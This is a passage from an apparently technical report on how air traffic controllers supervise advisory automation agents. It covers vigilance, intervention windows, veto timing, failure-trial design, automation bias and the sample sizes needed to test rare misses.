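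In this study, too, controllers misjudged their own performance. They rated it about the same in all conditions, while expert observers rated it lower whenever pilots could change course on their own authority. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

### Time on watch

People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This can't explain much of what Willems and Truitt found, because their runs lasted thirty minutes. They report that studies of radar and sonar operators usually found the decrement only after a considerable time, such as two hours.

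Some possible signs of slipping attention appear sooner. In a 1994 experiment by Stern and colleagues, people watched a simple radar simulation and looked for aircraft without labels, missing altitudes and conflicts. As the session went on, their blinking changed, their eyes moved less often and each glance lasted longer. The researchers took this as evidence that attention was slipping. Changes like these could reduce a controller's awareness beyond whatever is already lost by not being in charge, and the loss over a whole shift might be larger than short simulations suggest.

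Lapses of vigilance seem to be a fairly small part of the problem for controllers who are directing traffic. Endsley and Rodgers describe an analysis of incidents that controllers voluntarily reported to NASA. The most common failure was not looking at available information. Distraction by another task accounted for 53 percent of those cases, high workload for 18 percent and lapses of vigilance for 12 percent. But people can more easily report what distracted them than a moment when their attention faded, and these controllers had plenty to do. The proportions could be very different for controllers who mainly approve advice.

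*Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that task demand, time on watch, time of day and the passivity that automation brings all interact to affect vigilance. Controllers with too little to do disengage, while those with too much can no longer take everything in. Existing monitoring systems can't reliably distinguish these two states. They need different remedies, because giving an overloaded controller more to do would make things worse.

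The review selected studies that measured or predicted vigilance, mostly with brain signals or eye tracking, and most had between 10 and 30 participants. It is therefore more useful for learning how to detect lapses than for judging how much automation contributes to them. Aich and colleagues also point out that a lapse of vigilance leaves no trace in incident records. For an advisory agent, the log would record when the controller pressed the key to approve a clearance, but not whether they had thought about it.

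### A wandering mind

People's minds can wander well before they get tired. Gouraud and colleagues bring together research on mind wandering, meaning thoughts unrelated to the task, and on the out-of-the-loop problem. Estimates of the share of time people spend mind wandering range from 24 to 60 percent. It happens more when a task is easy, long, familiar or monotonous, and a quiet night shift with a reliable agent could be all four.

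The most relevant evidence comes from pilots. Casner and Schooler had them fly simulated approaches and asked at intervals what they were thinking about. Under higher levels of automation, pilots who had no interaction with the system thought more about unrelated things. They were inclined not to use the free time to plan the rest of the flight, although designers tend to hope they will.

Gouraud and colleagues describe a theory of how such lapses could lead to further lapses. A person whose mind has wandered takes in less of what is on the screen, so their understanding of the situation becomes less accurate. What happens next then means less to them and holds their attention less well. On this account, a controller who misses the reason for one clearance will find the next one harder to follow and will be more likely to miss the reason for that one too.

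Mind wandering is a poor explanation for the slowest answers in the Willems and Truitt experiment, though. Controllers were slowest when monitoring busy traffic, when they had more to follow and no plan to help them, whereas boredom should have made them slowest in quiet traffic. In an older experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe, people missed failures of an automated system when they also had two other tasks to do by hand, but not when watching the system was their only job. That also looks more like competition for attention than mind wandering.

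Records of real errors are also inconclusive. Endsley and Rodgers cite studies that found more losses of separation under low and moderate workload than under high workload. Boredom could explain this, but so could controllers spending more of their time in light and moderate traffic. Mind wandering is probably a real hazard during quiet periods, which is when Maastricht wants to start automating. The experiments with controllers more directly support the lack of a plan and the loss of predictability as explanations.

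### From watching traffic to approving advice

Most of these controllers were watching aircraft that someone else was separating, and none had recommendations to accept or reject. Approving a clearance at least makes the controller look at the aircraft concerned and respond. The doubled answer times and other figures from these experiments therefore do not apply directly to controllers supervising an advisory agent.

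A later FAA simulation came somewhat closer, because it gave controllers a decision-support tool while they still controlled traffic in pairs. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) found that more automation lowered awareness and raised workload. The data controller, who assists the one talking to pilots, looked less at the radar display and more at the tool. Yet where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they preferred the more automated conditions. Controllers using a tool can therefore lose awareness even while they remain in charge, and still appear to be working better. The tool may not be comparable to a modern agent that recommends a single clearance.

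The findings on passive monitoring apply most directly to aircraft about which the agent recommends nothing. Suppose the agent assumes that the northbound flight will climb quickly and therefore detects no conflict with the eastbound one. It makes no recommendation, so nothing prompts the controller to compare the two flights. For that pair, the controller is in nearly the same position as the people who watched the recording, except that the controller is still responsible for separation. A tester who asks only about aircraft on which the agent has just given advice would probably miss this loss of awareness.

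When the agent does give advice about an aircraft, controllers who choose a clearance themselves and then compare it with the agent's should keep more of the memory advantage than those who read the agent's choice and agree with it. Controllers who speak the clearance over the radio also still say the call sign and listen to the readback, while sending it with a keystroke may remove both steps. None of the experiments described here tested these inferences from the proposed causes. The NASA simulation described earlier offers some indirect support, because controllers who still worked out the solutions answered questions only slightly more slowly when software found the conflicts.

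A steady stream of recommendations should also make monitoring less boring than watching a screen that requires no action. But it may do little to keep the controller alert for bad recommendations, because they are rare. A controller can respond to every recommendation without paying attention to whether it is good.

Even sound advice could make the traffic harder to follow. The Maastricht prototype favours direct routes, and direct routes alone reduced the Jacksonville controllers' awareness, even though they were still giving every clearance. Those controllers were used to airways, so controllers who work with direct routes every day may cope better. An agent that solves problems in ways its controller wouldn't have chosen could have a similar effect on any route, because the controller then has to remember the agent's plan and the agent's reasons for it.

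## Working out how much time there is to intervene

A controller who has lost part of the picture can often rebuild it by studying the radar display, if there is enough time. The time available, called the intervention window, runs from when someone could first notice an error to the last moment when a correction would still preserve separation. Much of it is taken up by steps the controller can't speed up, such as the radio exchange and the aircraft's response.

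### From noticing to separation

To correct an error, the controller has to notice it, understand it, choose a remedy and transmit a clearance. The pilot reads the clearance back and sets up the manoeuvre, and the aircraft starts to turn or climb. Only then does separation begin to build up. The steps after the controller speaks are the easiest to time, so it makes sense to work backwards from the moment when the aircraft would come too close:

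controller's time = time until the breach − time the manoeuvre needs − time for radio and aircraft response

Radio transmissions at five busy American approach facilities lasted 2.8 seconds on average, with 1.7 seconds of silence between them, according to the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*. An instruction and its readback therefore take seven or eight seconds. Only 1.16 percent of messages in the sample were blocked or clipped.

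The aircraft's response takes longer and varies more. Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control clearances*, examined about 830,000 real clearances from Swedish airspace. Excluding delays above 90 seconds, aircraft took an average of 20.5 seconds after a clearance to make 5 percent of the requested change, which the researchers counted as the first sign of a response. The most common delay was about 11 seconds, but some aircraft took over a minute. Responses were slower at high levels, where en-route controllers work, and 10 to 20 percent slower at night. The researchers also trained a model to predict the delay, but for level changes it did hardly better than assuming the average every time.

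ICAO's safety analysts have traditionally allowed 30 seconds for a pilot to react to a critical instruction, as Krauth, Gaume and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*. In one case they reconstructed from Maastricht radio recordings, the pilot read the instruction back after 3 seconds and the aircraft began to turn after 22. Pilots may need less than 30 seconds when the instruction is urgent. Wüstenbecker and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots reacted to high-priority conflict warnings in the cockpit in under 8 seconds, and to less urgent ones in about 15. Controllers can convey urgency by adding "immediately", but SKYbrary's *Urgency Instructions and Clearances* points out that nobody can specify exactly how many radar updates a controller should wait before concluding that the pilot isn't complying.

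The controller's own share of the time is harder to measure, because recordings of real traffic don't show when a controller first noticed a conflict. In a simulator, researchers can start timing at an alert. In the early 1990s the FAA tested an advisory agent that showed en-route controllers one suggested manoeuvre with a conflict alert. In *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992), three controllers told to judge every suggestion took 12.7 seconds on average to notice one, read it and start saying that it was acceptable. Three others could use the tool as they wished and did so only 16 times in 16 hours. The researchers could time 14 of those uses, in which one controller averaged 6 seconds and another 24.

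In *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (1992), Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues repeated the test with improved software and eight controllers. The controllers took 17.7 seconds on average to respond, with times ranging from 3 to 71 seconds. The researchers combined these results with earlier data on pilots and proposed an upper limit of 49 seconds between when the suggestion appears and when the pilot first touches the controls.

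The traffic was heavy and the controllers considered the tool unreliable, which may have slowed them down. On the other hand, the times cover only suggestions that the controllers accepted. Rejecting a suggestion and finding a better one should take longer, and neither test measured that. The controllers also had an alert that showed them where to look, which they wouldn't have if an agent overlooked a conflict.

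### Two aircraft head-on

Suppose two aircraft at 35,000 feet are flying straight at each other at 480 knots each, and are 40 nautical miles apart. The rules on odd and even levels should prevent this, so something has already gone wrong. Perhaps one levelled off at the wrong height. Each aircraft covers 8 miles a minute, so the gap between them closes at 16 miles a minute. It has to shrink by 35 miles before they are 5 miles apart, which takes about 131 seconds.

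The controller could turn one of them by 30 degrees. Because both fly at the same speed, the turned aircraft then approaches the other along a line 15 degrees off the original one, as seen from the other cockpit. If they are *d* miles apart when the turn takes effect, they will pass *d* × sin 15°, or about 0.26 *d*, miles apart. To pass at least 5 miles apart, they must be at least 19.3 miles apart when the turn takes effect, and they reach that distance after 78 seconds. Allowing 30 seconds for radio and aircraft response leaves the controller 48 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do.

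Alternatively, one aircraft could climb 1,000 feet. At 1,500 feet a minute this takes 40 seconds, so the climb has to start within 91 seconds, and the controller has 61 seconds to intervene.

These figures assume no wind, constant speeds, empty airspace nearby, and an aircraft that turns instantly or reaches its full rate of climb at once. An airliner banking at 25 degrees would need about 28 seconds to turn through 30 degrees at this speed, so it has to start turning when the two aircraft are still 23 miles apart. Climb rates also vary. Wüstenbecker and colleagues found an average of about 2,300 feet a minute across all heights, but a heavy aircraft near its ceiling may climb much more slowly. All times in the table start when the aircraft are 40 miles apart.

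| Remedy | Latest start of the manoeuvre | Latest moment for the controller to act |
|---|---|---|
| 30-degree turn, treated as instant | 78 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 30-degree turn at a 25-degree bank | 63 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 1,000-foot climb at 2,300 feet a minute | 105 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 1,000-foot climb at 1,500 feet a minute | 91 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 1,000-foot climb at 500 feet a minute | 11 seconds | Already too late |

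A 12-second delay, such as Griffiths and others have measured, would use up a quarter of the 48-second window and more than a third of the 33-second window.

A controller who took the average 17.7 seconds to approve good advice would be in time for every remedy that can still work, but one who took 71 seconds would be in time only for the fastest climb. The National Research Council argued that safety after a failure depends on the margin between the time available and the time people need, and warned that a safety model based on median response times can have very different implications from one based on the longest. It also expected automation to reduce this margin, because denser traffic would leave less time to respond and controllers with fading skills would react more slowly.

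### Correcting advice after accepting it

In the same scene, suppose the agent recommends the climb based on a predicted rate of 1,500 feet a minute, and the controller accepts after 20 seconds. Thirty seconds later the aircraft begins to climb, but at only 500 feet a minute. When the two aircraft come within 5 miles of each other, the climbing one will be about 680 feet above the other instead of 1,000.

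The display doesn't show that the climb is slow until it begins, and the aircraft then takes 12 seconds to gain its first 100 feet. The controller therefore has little chance of noticing before 62 seconds, when it is too late to turn the aircraft. The controller can still have the other aircraft descend if the level below is free. That aircraft needs to lose about 320 feet, which takes 13 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute, so the controller has to give the instruction by 88 seconds. That leaves 26 seconds to recognise that the climb is slow, rule out a turn and check the level below. If the controller misses that deadline, the two aircraft will lose separation but may not collide, and conflict alerts and collision avoidance equipment are still available as later defences.

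If the controller had asked, before accepting, whether the aircraft could climb fast enough, up to 28 seconds would still have been left to order a turn instead. This is a practical reason for the NATS rule of ensuring separation, because a clearance that depends on a certain rate of climb can fail when it is too late for most of the remedies.

A recommendation can also solve one conflict and create another. Suppose the agent recommends the turn, the controller again accepts after 20 seconds, and the turn takes effect at 50 seconds. This is early enough to keep the original pair apart, but the new heading leads towards a third aircraft at the same level, 17 miles away, and these two close at 12 miles a minute. They will be within 5 miles of each other one minute later, at 110 seconds, sooner than the original pair would have been.

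Climbing out of the new conflict takes 70 seconds, with 30 for radio and response and 40 for the climb. The controller has to order the climb by the 40-second mark, before the aircraft has turned. The controller therefore has 20 seconds after accepting the advice to notice the mistake, while the radar display still shows the aircraft on its old heading. Cancelling the turn would bring back the first conflict, so the controller has to find an instruction that solves both conflicts and give it to a pilot who has just read back a different one.

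The new conflict would be much easier to catch before the controller sends the clearance. Maastricht's clearance menus, which mark unsafe headings, could help. But a controller who approves advice with a single keystroke may never open the menu, so the designer would have to build the same check into the approval.

### The double bind

In these examples the controller sees every recommendation. Many plans for automation go further and have people step in only when something goes wrong, which is called management by exception. The idea comes from business, where the engineer Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that managers receive only condensed reports that pointed out unusual results. Free flight would have applied management by exception to air traffic controllers.

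In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods examined what this would demand of controllers. No such system existed, so they devised "future incidents", plausible failures set in the proposed system. They gathered four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot in front of a mock-up of a future radar display, and prepared them with imitation pages from future handbooks. The display was a still picture that the participants marked up as they talked, and they had no time limit.

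In the incident they describe most fully, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft loses its radio just after reporting the start of a climb. Its altitude reports stop too. The group couldn't establish its height or agree on where it would go. One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would be a scramble and would waste airspace. Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controller with messages. Taking control of only the leading aircraft might have steered them into those behind, whose pilots would still be choosing their own paths. Even a general warning seemed pointless, because nobody knew what to warn about. Eventually one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

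Dekker and Woods concluded that controllers in this position face a double bind. If they intervene early, they have little evidence that anything is wrong, and they have to restrict many aircraft because they can't tell which ones matter. If they wait, they get the evidence but lose the time to act on it. Controllers therefore couldn't decide when to intervene separately from how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from the pilots, and the group didn't agree on any of the three.

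The study can't provide response times and included only four controllers, though Dekker and Woods report the same pattern in their other incidents, which included thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They argue that training could never remove the dilemma, but they did not test this. The result is more striking because the group had no time limit and still failed to settle on an intervention.

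An advisory agent makes early intervention easier, because the controller already has authority over the aircraft and can reject a recommendation without taking control back from a pilot. But rejecting advice on a vague suspicion still takes effort and often gives the flight a less direct route. The controller also learns little from it because, as Dekker and Woods observe, nobody can tell after an early intervention whether it was necessary. They expected controllers to drift back towards intervening later, until a close call made them cautious again.

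### When to call the controller

Dekker and Woods argue that designers can't avoid the dilemma by having software call the controller when some measurement, such as the time until a predicted breach, crosses a threshold. In their view, this only moves the decision into the machine, where the threshold usually comes too early or too late.

The head-on example shows why no single warning threshold suits both a fast climb and a slow one. The controller has to order the turn 84 seconds before the breach, if the turn is treated as instant, and the climb at 1,500 feet a minute 70 seconds before. A warning two minutes ahead therefore leaves 36 seconds to order the turn and 50 to order the climb. But a climb at 500 feet a minute has to be ordered 150 seconds before, so the same warning comes 30 seconds too late. Maastricht also has a near-term conflict alert that looks six minutes ahead (de Rooij,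 Tisza and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*). That would allow more than four and a half minutes to order the turn. However, many conflicts predicted so early disappear by themselves, and a controller who is called to all of them is back to monitoring everything.

A threshold also measures the wrong thing. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, such as two aircraft on course to lose separation, from an exception, which is an anomaly that whoever is in charge isn't handling well. The controller needs to hear about exceptions, because a conflict that the agent is solving properly doesn't call for intervention. The agent is unlikely to report its own exceptions, since if it could recognise that its solution was bad, it would presumably have recommended a different one.

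The agent can only report that it has no solution, and by then the time left to intervene is already shrinking. In the later FAA test, the tool offered no solution for 746 of 1,411 conflict alerts. In some of those cases the aircraft had already lost separation or would have done so before the software finished calculating, and in others another facility was controlling one of the aircraft. Dekker and Woods would prefer software that keeps the supervisor informed of how much difficulty it is having with a problem, so that the supervisor can look into it before the software runs out of options. They did not test such a design.

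### A time limit on the veto

De Rooij and colleagues use "management by exception" more narrowly, for software that issues a clearance unless the controller vetoes it in time. They call the alternative, in which the controller has to accept the clearance first, "management by consent". A time-limited veto lets a sound clearance reach the aircraft even if the controller is busy or distracted, but it adds a second deadline unrelated to the traffic.

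Suppose the agent in the head-on example displays its recommended turn at the start and sends it to the pilot after 15 seconds. Controllers in the later FAA test took 17.7 seconds on average to approve a suggestion, so a controller working at that pace would still be checking when the clearance went out. A controller who found a fault three seconds after that would have 30 seconds left to order a different turn, but would first have to stop a pilot who was already acting on the original clearance.

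Extending the veto period to 40 seconds would allow most controllers to finish checking, but anyone who rejected the advice at the last moment would have 8 seconds to think of an alternative and start transmitting it. The delay would also do harm when the advice is good, because an aircraft cleared at 40 seconds would not begin to turn until 70 seconds. That would be soon enough if the aircraft could change heading instantly, but a real turn takes time and would need to begin 7 seconds earlier.

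The veto period therefore has to be long enough for a slow controller to check the advice, and the rest of the window has to be long enough for the same controller to replace it. A window of 33 or 48 seconds is probably too short for both. A veto period suits conflicts that the agent finds many minutes ahead, and if the controller can also approve the advice early, there is no need to wait for the timer. De Rooij and colleagues would still require consent for any proposal that affects a flight the controller is directing personally, because an automatic clearance could disrupt the controller's plan.

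## Testing how controllers respond when the advice is wrong

Testers run failure trials to find out whether controllers correct bad advice within the intervention window, the time available to do so. In these simulations, the advisory agent works properly for a while and then, without warning, makes a mistake that the testers planted. A comparison group handles the same traffic without the agent, because unaided controllers also miss conflicts and give poor clearances.

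### Choosing the error

An agent can overlook a conflict, recommend something unsafe, or recommend something that obeys the rules but leaves no margin. In the earlier example, the agent might overlook the conflict between the northbound and eastbound flights, and the controller would have to find it unprompted. It might recommend turning the northbound flight towards a third aircraft, but then the controller is at least looking at one of the flights involved. Or it might recommend the climb straight to 37,000 feet, and the controller would have to question advice that will often turn out fine.

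Controllers may cope well with one kind of error and badly with another, so a trial of unsafe recommendations can't show how they would respond to a missed conflict. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) compared automation that tended to miss conflicts with automation that tended to raise false alarms. Controllers did somewhat worse when the automation missed conflicts, but the paper describes the difference as only a marginal trend.

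### What subtle errors look like

Errors that testers invent may be easier to spot than those a real agent would make. Staff from NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter collected some real agent errors when they tested two research agents on exam exercises for NATS trainees. Carvell and colleagues explain that one agent, Hawk, follows rules its developers based on expert interviews. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient paths by adjusting each flight's planned route and levels. College instructors watched each agent in three half-hour exercises and graded it, and a certified assessor then gave an overall verdict.

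In January 2025, the assessor judged safety unsatisfactory for both agents, although neither lost separation between any aircraft. The developers revised Hawk and had it tested again that August. Its grades for controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors rose to satisfactory, but its grade for safety did not. In comments on Hawk, the assessor mentioned one unsafe clearance, with headings added only afterwards, and six failures to ensure separation.

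These agents controlled the simulated traffic without a supervising controller, so the tests can't show whether one would have caught the errors. However, testers could present the same clearances to controllers as recommendations. The unsafe clearance would be especially useful, because a controller who approves clearances one at a time would see it before the headings that were supposed to make it safe.

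Testers also need to agree on what counts as an error. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers saw strong agreement in the grades, and instructors were as consistent about agents as about trainees, but instructors could still disagree about borderline cases. A controller who accepts a clearance that some instructors would also accept hasn't clearly failed. Testers could avoid such cases by showing planned errors to several instructors in advance and discarding any they disagree about.

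The simulated aircraft must also fly as the testers intended, or the planted conflict may disappear. To check this, Carvell and colleagues took the clearances from trainees' exercises at the college, replayed them in their own simulator, and compared the flight paths with the originals. They accepted differences of up to 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet. Between 92 and 100 percent of aircraft in each exercise stayed within those limits, and they checked the rest by hand.

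A 500-foot tolerance may suit an exercise with obvious conflicts, but it is too loose for a test of marginal advice. In the earlier slow-climb example, the aircraft was only about 320 feet short of the separation minimum. A simulator error of that size could turn a bad recommendation into a good one. Average vertical errors in the NATS work were under 40 feet, so testers could set a much stricter limit for the aircraft that matter to the test.

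### Making the failure rare and timing it

A controller who has just seen the agent fail will probably watch it more closely. The first failure is therefore the best test of how controllers behave when they expect good advice, and it should come after a long run of sound recommendations. Later failures are still worth including, but testers should analyse them separately because they measure how well a warned controller performs.

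An early FAA experiment shows how to set up such a test. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), forty students watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two on the same path were at the same height. Half of the students had an aid that pointed out these conflicts but missed two of them, one in the first half-hour and one in the last fifteen minutes. The unaided students saw the same traffic. The aid missed one set of two conflicts for half of the aided group and a different set for the other half, so that an unusually easy or difficult conflict would not decide the result.

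The conflict also has to give controllers a realistic amount of time to respond. Every controller will fail if the time to intervene runs out before anyone could notice the error, and nearly everyone may succeed if they have ten minutes. Running the scenario first with a few unaided controllers would show whether the time allowed falls between these extremes.

Testers must also decide whether to leave the short-term conflict alert on. A trial with the alert shows how well the whole arrangement works, but it can make the human check look better than it is. Suppose a controller approves the climb straight to 37,000 feet and stops it at 34,000 once the alert flashes. The aircraft stay separated only because of the alert. Testers should therefore record what prompted the controller to act, and they may want to run some trials without the alert.

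### Recording what happened

A failure trial should record whether the controller noticed the error, whether the response was correct, how long the response took and how far apart the aircraft stayed, because no single measure is enough.

It is hard to observe a controller noticing an error, so testers usually have to rely on an action, such as rejecting the advice or asking the pilot about the rate of climb. They can also ask the controller straight after the run, but by then the outcome may influence the answer. Testers should measure response time from the moment someone could first have noticed the error. For a bad recommendation, that is usually when it appears, but for a slow climb, it is when the problem can first be seen in the aircraft's height.

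The share of controllers who respond within the intervention window is more informative than the average response time, which is misleading because it leaves out controllers who never respond. If five of ten controllers respond in 10 seconds and five never do, the average is 10 seconds. If all ten respond in 20 seconds, the average is twice as long, but the group is clearly safer.

Rejecting the advice quickly is also of little use if the replacement clearance is no better. Testers therefore need to judge the final set of clearances. Measuring the distance between the aircraft isn't enough, because they may stay far enough apart even when a clearance leaves no margin. To find out whether the controller had ensured separation, testers can rerun the final clearances with a slower climb, and once more with no further radio contact.

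The trial should also count rejections of good advice. A controller who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but get no benefit from the agent. If only 2 of 200 recommendations are bad, a controller who also rejects 10 percent of the good ones turns down about 20 of them. That might be worthwhile to catch two dangerous recommendations, but testers need the count to judge.

### Complacency and automation bias

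Researchers describe two ways people rely too much on automation. Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means following automated advice in place of one's own assessment, or assuming all is well because the automation hasn't flagged a problem. A controller with automation bias may look at all the relevant facts and still defer to the agent.

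Both can end with a controller approving the same bad clearance, so testers need eye tracking and the unaided group to tell the two apart. The invented patterns below show how a tester might interpret records from a trial in which the agent recommends climbing the northbound flight straight to 37,000 feet, or misses the conflict altogether.

| What the controller did | What unaided controllers did | Likely explanation |
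|---|---|---|
| Approved the climb in three seconds without looking at the eastbound flight, and had checked few earlier recommendations | Nearly all compared the two flights | Complacency |
| Looked at both flights for ten seconds, then approved the climb | Very few cleared the flight straight to 37,000 feet | Automation bias |
| Looked at both flights for ten seconds, then approved the climb | Many gave the same clearance | An ordinary misjudgement |
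| Received no recommendation and never compared the two flights | Most found the conflict | Complacency, with the agent's silence taken as reassurance |

Without the unaided group, a tester would attribute too many of the wrong clearances to the agent's advice. If 8 of 20 advised controllers approve the climb, and 5 of 20 unaided controllers give the same clearance, the advice accounts for about 3 of the 8 approvals.

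Complacency is harder to establish because testers have to know how much checking the agent's reliability warrants. Checking one recommendation in ten is probably too little if the agent makes an error every day. It might be reasonable if the agent makes one every ten years, but it is hard to say how much checking is enough when a missed error could kill people. If controllers check less than they do when working unaided, that is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove they are complacent.

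Asking controllers how much they trust the agent isn't enough either; testers need to see what they do with its advice. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2016), people trusted an aid less when it was unreliable but depended on it just as much. Rovira and Parasuraman likewise found that imperfect automation made controllers more confident that they could manage without it, yet performance was significantly worse.

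### What happened when controllers' aids failed

Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to rely on the aid and overlook what it missed, but their results only partly supported this. The aided group found 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed, and the unaided group found 36. But at the first failure, aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the conflict, compared with 14.1 seconds for unaided students. By the second failure, the gap had shrunk to about two seconds and was no longer statistically significant.

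An extra 14 seconds would matter in a case like the head-on example, where the controller has less than a minute to order a turn. The delay seems to have arisen because aided students put less effort into comparing heights. They were evidently still watching the display, since they noticed an aircraft whose height had disappeared from its label just as quickly as the other students did.

The similar detection rates are weak evidence that the aid is safe, because the groups were small. All the misses happened in the last half-hour, when 5 of the 20 aided students and 4 of the 20 unaided students missed a conflict. These results are compatible with anything from a cut in the miss rate of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 30.

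Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid for finding conflicts in simulated free flight. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had less workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less, which suggests that they missed it because they checked less. The finding is based on one conflict, so it doesn't show how often controllers would miss others.

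An aid may also draw controllers' attention away from searching for conflicts when it is working properly. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain losses of separation in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012 that occurred although the conflict detection tool had worked as designed. They tracked controllers' eyes in the field and suggest that time spent examining the potential conflicts the tool flags may leave less time for finding others. This is only a possible explanation of the incidents, but it comes from real operations, where controllers had years to get used to their equipment.

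Experiments with aids that propose solutions have been more encouraging. Trapsilawati and colleagues divided 24 participants between medium and heavy traffic and had them work with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid and no aid. The unreliable aid was right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, its solution led to a second conflict, either soon afterwards or after a longer interval. Even with the unreliable aid, participants resolved conflicts better and with less workload than without an aid, and their situational awareness did not suffer. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) later reported benefits for both novices and professional controllers, though these came partly from a display of aircraft heights that may help people spot faulty advice.

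NASA tested much more ambitious automation in 2010. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) describes four three-hour runs with active and retired controllers and supervisors. Traffic was two to three times the normal level, and some sectors held more than 60 aircraft at once. The software itself found conflicts and sent solutions to the aircraft. It left the decision to the controller only if the solution required a turn of more than 60 degrees or a similarly drastic change of altitude or speed. When a loss of separation was less than three minutes away, it calculated an emergency turn and sent that too.

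The researchers varied the traffic, the weather and the pressure to meet arrival times, but not the software's reliability, so any faults that controllers encountered were the software's own rather than planted for a controlled comparison. Homola, Martin and colleagues report in *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment* that these faults mainly concerned conflicts at short notice, mostly because the paths of climbing and descending aircraft were uncertain. Controllers rated the acceptability of their role 4.33 out of 5, but wanted direct control of climbs and descents and more say over the emergency turns.

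This supports using slow climbs as planted errors, since they are also hard to predict in practice. But it is weak evidence on whether controllers can catch an agent's mistakes, because a person can't check every pair of aircraft at three times the normal traffic, and most labels on the NASA display showed only the aircraft's altitude and whether it was climbing or descending. A designer who plans for such traffic has already accepted that the controller won't find most of the conflicts the software misses.

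### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Metzger and Parasuraman looked at a conflict for which the automation was no help, while Trapsilawati and colleagues compared whole blocks of work in which most of the advice was good. An aid can improve the average and still make its own failures more dangerous. Suppose controllers solve 80 percent of conflicts without help, 95 percent with good advice and 60 percent with bad advice. If the advice is good four times in five, they solve 88 percent overall:

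0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88

The aid has raised the overall success rate by 8 percentage points, but on the conflicts it gets wrong, controllers do 20 points worse than they would have done alone. The average might matter most to someone deciding whether to buy the aid, but assessing how well controllers catch its errors requires the results for those conflicts alone.

The type of failure matters too, because a bad solution, unlike a missed conflict, still alerts the controller to the conflict. Trapsilawati and Chen's *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and SA* describes a simulator in which the aid proposes a manoeuvre two minutes before the conflict, so the proposal also works as an alarm. A controller who distrusts the solution can ignore it and still benefit from the warning. That could explain much of the advantage of imperfect resolution aids, though separating the effect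 of the warning from that of the solution would require a third group that received only the alarm.

Participants' expectations may explain some of the rest. Thackray and Touchstone told the aided students that the aid would miss some conflicts and that catching these was an important part of their task. The students apparently took this seriously, because they reported as much effort and attention as the unaided group. People also learn quickly that advice can fail when it is wrong one time in five. Neither situation resembles that of a controller who has used an agent for months without seeing it make a serious mistake. The experiments also differ in how much of the work the automation does, which Griffiths and others studied directly.

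### Rare failures and small samples

If an agent is good enough to be approved, controllers will rarely see it fail in service. Suppose it makes 40 recommendations an hour and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. A controller would see a dangerous one every 250 working hours on average, or perhaps once in two months. The students in Thackray and Touchstone's study saw one failure an hour. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate how alert controllers will be, at least when failures are frequent enough for participants to expect them.

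Student participants add a further uncertainty, because experienced controllers might handle bad advice better or worse than students do. Experienced controllers have practised finding conflicts and might notice bad advice sooner. But they also have more habits to lose, and students who take part for two hours have no time to become used to a reliable tool. In the 2017 work by Trapsilawati and colleagues, professional controllers benefited from imperfect advice, so the average benefit isn't confined to novices. However, Metzger and Parasuraman found harm among experienced controllers, so expertise doesn't remove the problem.

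Even a perfect result from professionals would leave considerable doubt about rare misses. Suppose testers run 60 independent failure trials and controllers catch the error every time. If the true miss rate were 5 percent, the chance of this happening would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

Sixty successes don't rule out a miss rate of about 5 percent, because a result with a probability of 4.6 percent is unlikely but possible. The usual 95 percent upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 4.9 percent. A single miss in 60 trials would raise that limit to about 7.7 percent.

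To show that controllers miss fewer than 1 percent of errors, testers need about 300 trials without a miss. Showing that they miss fewer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the miss rate that testers want to rule out. Each controller can meet a first failure only once, so testing 300 first failures requires 300 controllers. Few organisations could spare that many for a simulator experiment.

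Repeating the test with the same people doesn't solve this, because their results are not independent. A controller who checks carefully will probably catch most errors, and one who approves everything on sight will miss most of them. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent trials the repeated ones are worth:

effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per controller − 1) × *r*)

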